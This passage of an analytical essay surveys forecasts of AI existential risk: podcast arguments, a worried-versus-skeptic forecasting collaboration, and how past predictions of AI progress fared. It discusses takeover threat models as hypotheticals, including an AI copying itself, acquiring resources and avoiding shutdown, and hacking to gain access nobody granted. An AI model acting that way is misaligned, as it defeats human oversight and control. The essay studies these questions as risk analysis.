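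The reasons people give may be more useful than their numerical estimates. Koçak and colleagues, who used language models to reconstruct LeCun's argument, did the same for the arguments about AI in almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and judged that in 82% of the pairs one person could not consistently hold both. The figure was 37% in the debate about jobs and 26% in the debate about AI and human relationships, where the two sides were more often talking about different things.

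Most of the underlying disagreements about existential risk were about cause and effect (40%) or future events (26%). Another 19% were about current facts and 11% about values. Definitions cause a lot of trouble in the surveys but accounted for only 4% here, perhaps because guests on a long podcast explain what they mean.

Very few of the optimists relied on the objection from weakness.

| Reason for optimism | Speakers who gave it |
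|---|---|
| There is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term | 10 |
| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting by itself | 8 |
| People design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave us | 5 |
| Computing infrastructure takes years to build, which rules out a fast takeover | 2 |
| AI would die out with the civilization that maintains it, and some people would survive | 1 |
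| The Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 |
| Biological weapons take practical expertise that AI can't supply | 1 |

The objection that AI would be too weak to act isn't a bad one just because few speakers made it. Fridman chose the guests, and most of them were never asked whether an AI could run a power station. But the table suggests that public optimism has rested mostly on the belief that superintelligence is far away or that AI would have no wish to harm us. The first belief has become harder to hold since 2018. People who give it up but remain optimistic will need another reason, and may turn to the objection from weakness.

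### When the two sides talked to each other

In 2023 Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to argue for about two months. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. During the project the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

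The two sides nevertheless made similar forecasts about AI's mental abilities. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Some skeptics argued that an AI would still be too weak to do severe damage without strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people, much as Lee says of the last 1% of a job.

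The skeptics also expected change to be far slower. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point, because the skeptics thought an AI could have those abilities and still be far from able to end civilization.

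### How much past mistakes should count

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it slightly.

| Subject and forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
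|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |
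| Large effects on economic output and employment (Todd and most forecasters) | Not yet | Not by October 2026 |

Other reviews are more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The most alarming scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

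The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to trust them less about it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, as it did, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. On this result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts 79% of the weight, because 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3) is about 0.79. The weighted estimate for extinction would then rise from 1.7% to 2.4%, still far below the figures given by Hubinger or the summit's attendees.

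Even this assumes that people who are better at predicting mathematics are also better at predicting extinction. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) concludes that the experts were all wrong about the pace. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early questions, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

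Skeptics who are wrong about how quickly AI will advance also need not change their conclusion. The skeptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If that chance rose to 100% and nothing else changed, their risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. An early arrival could leave people less time to prepare defenses, which would be a good reason for a skeptic to raise the estimate further. But among the summit's attendees, too, the expected date of human-level AI explained only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

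The last row of Todd's table is the most relevant to the objection that AI would be too weak to act, and the cautious forecasters were right about it. AI far exceeded expectations at mathematics and programming but has not yet transformed the economy. Benchmarks present problems in a form the model can work on, and revenue measures what people will pay for AI that works for them. Neither measures whether an AI could run a chip factory or keep a laboratory staffed against its owners' wishes. Forecasters can extrapolate from years of test scores, but they have no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from.

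Hacking is an exception, because an AI that is better at it can gain access nobody gave it. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where it was 20 percentage points too low. So the skeptics' confidence that AI will stay confined to the access people give it deserves less trust than their doubts about robots.

Forecasters have since adjusted their timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median superforecaster expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting programs have improved and now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their performance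 declines on other kinds. Extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of it. Forecasters could be tested on questions more closely related to physical power, such as how many people a chip factory will need in 2030, or how many humanoid robots will be doing ordinary factory work.
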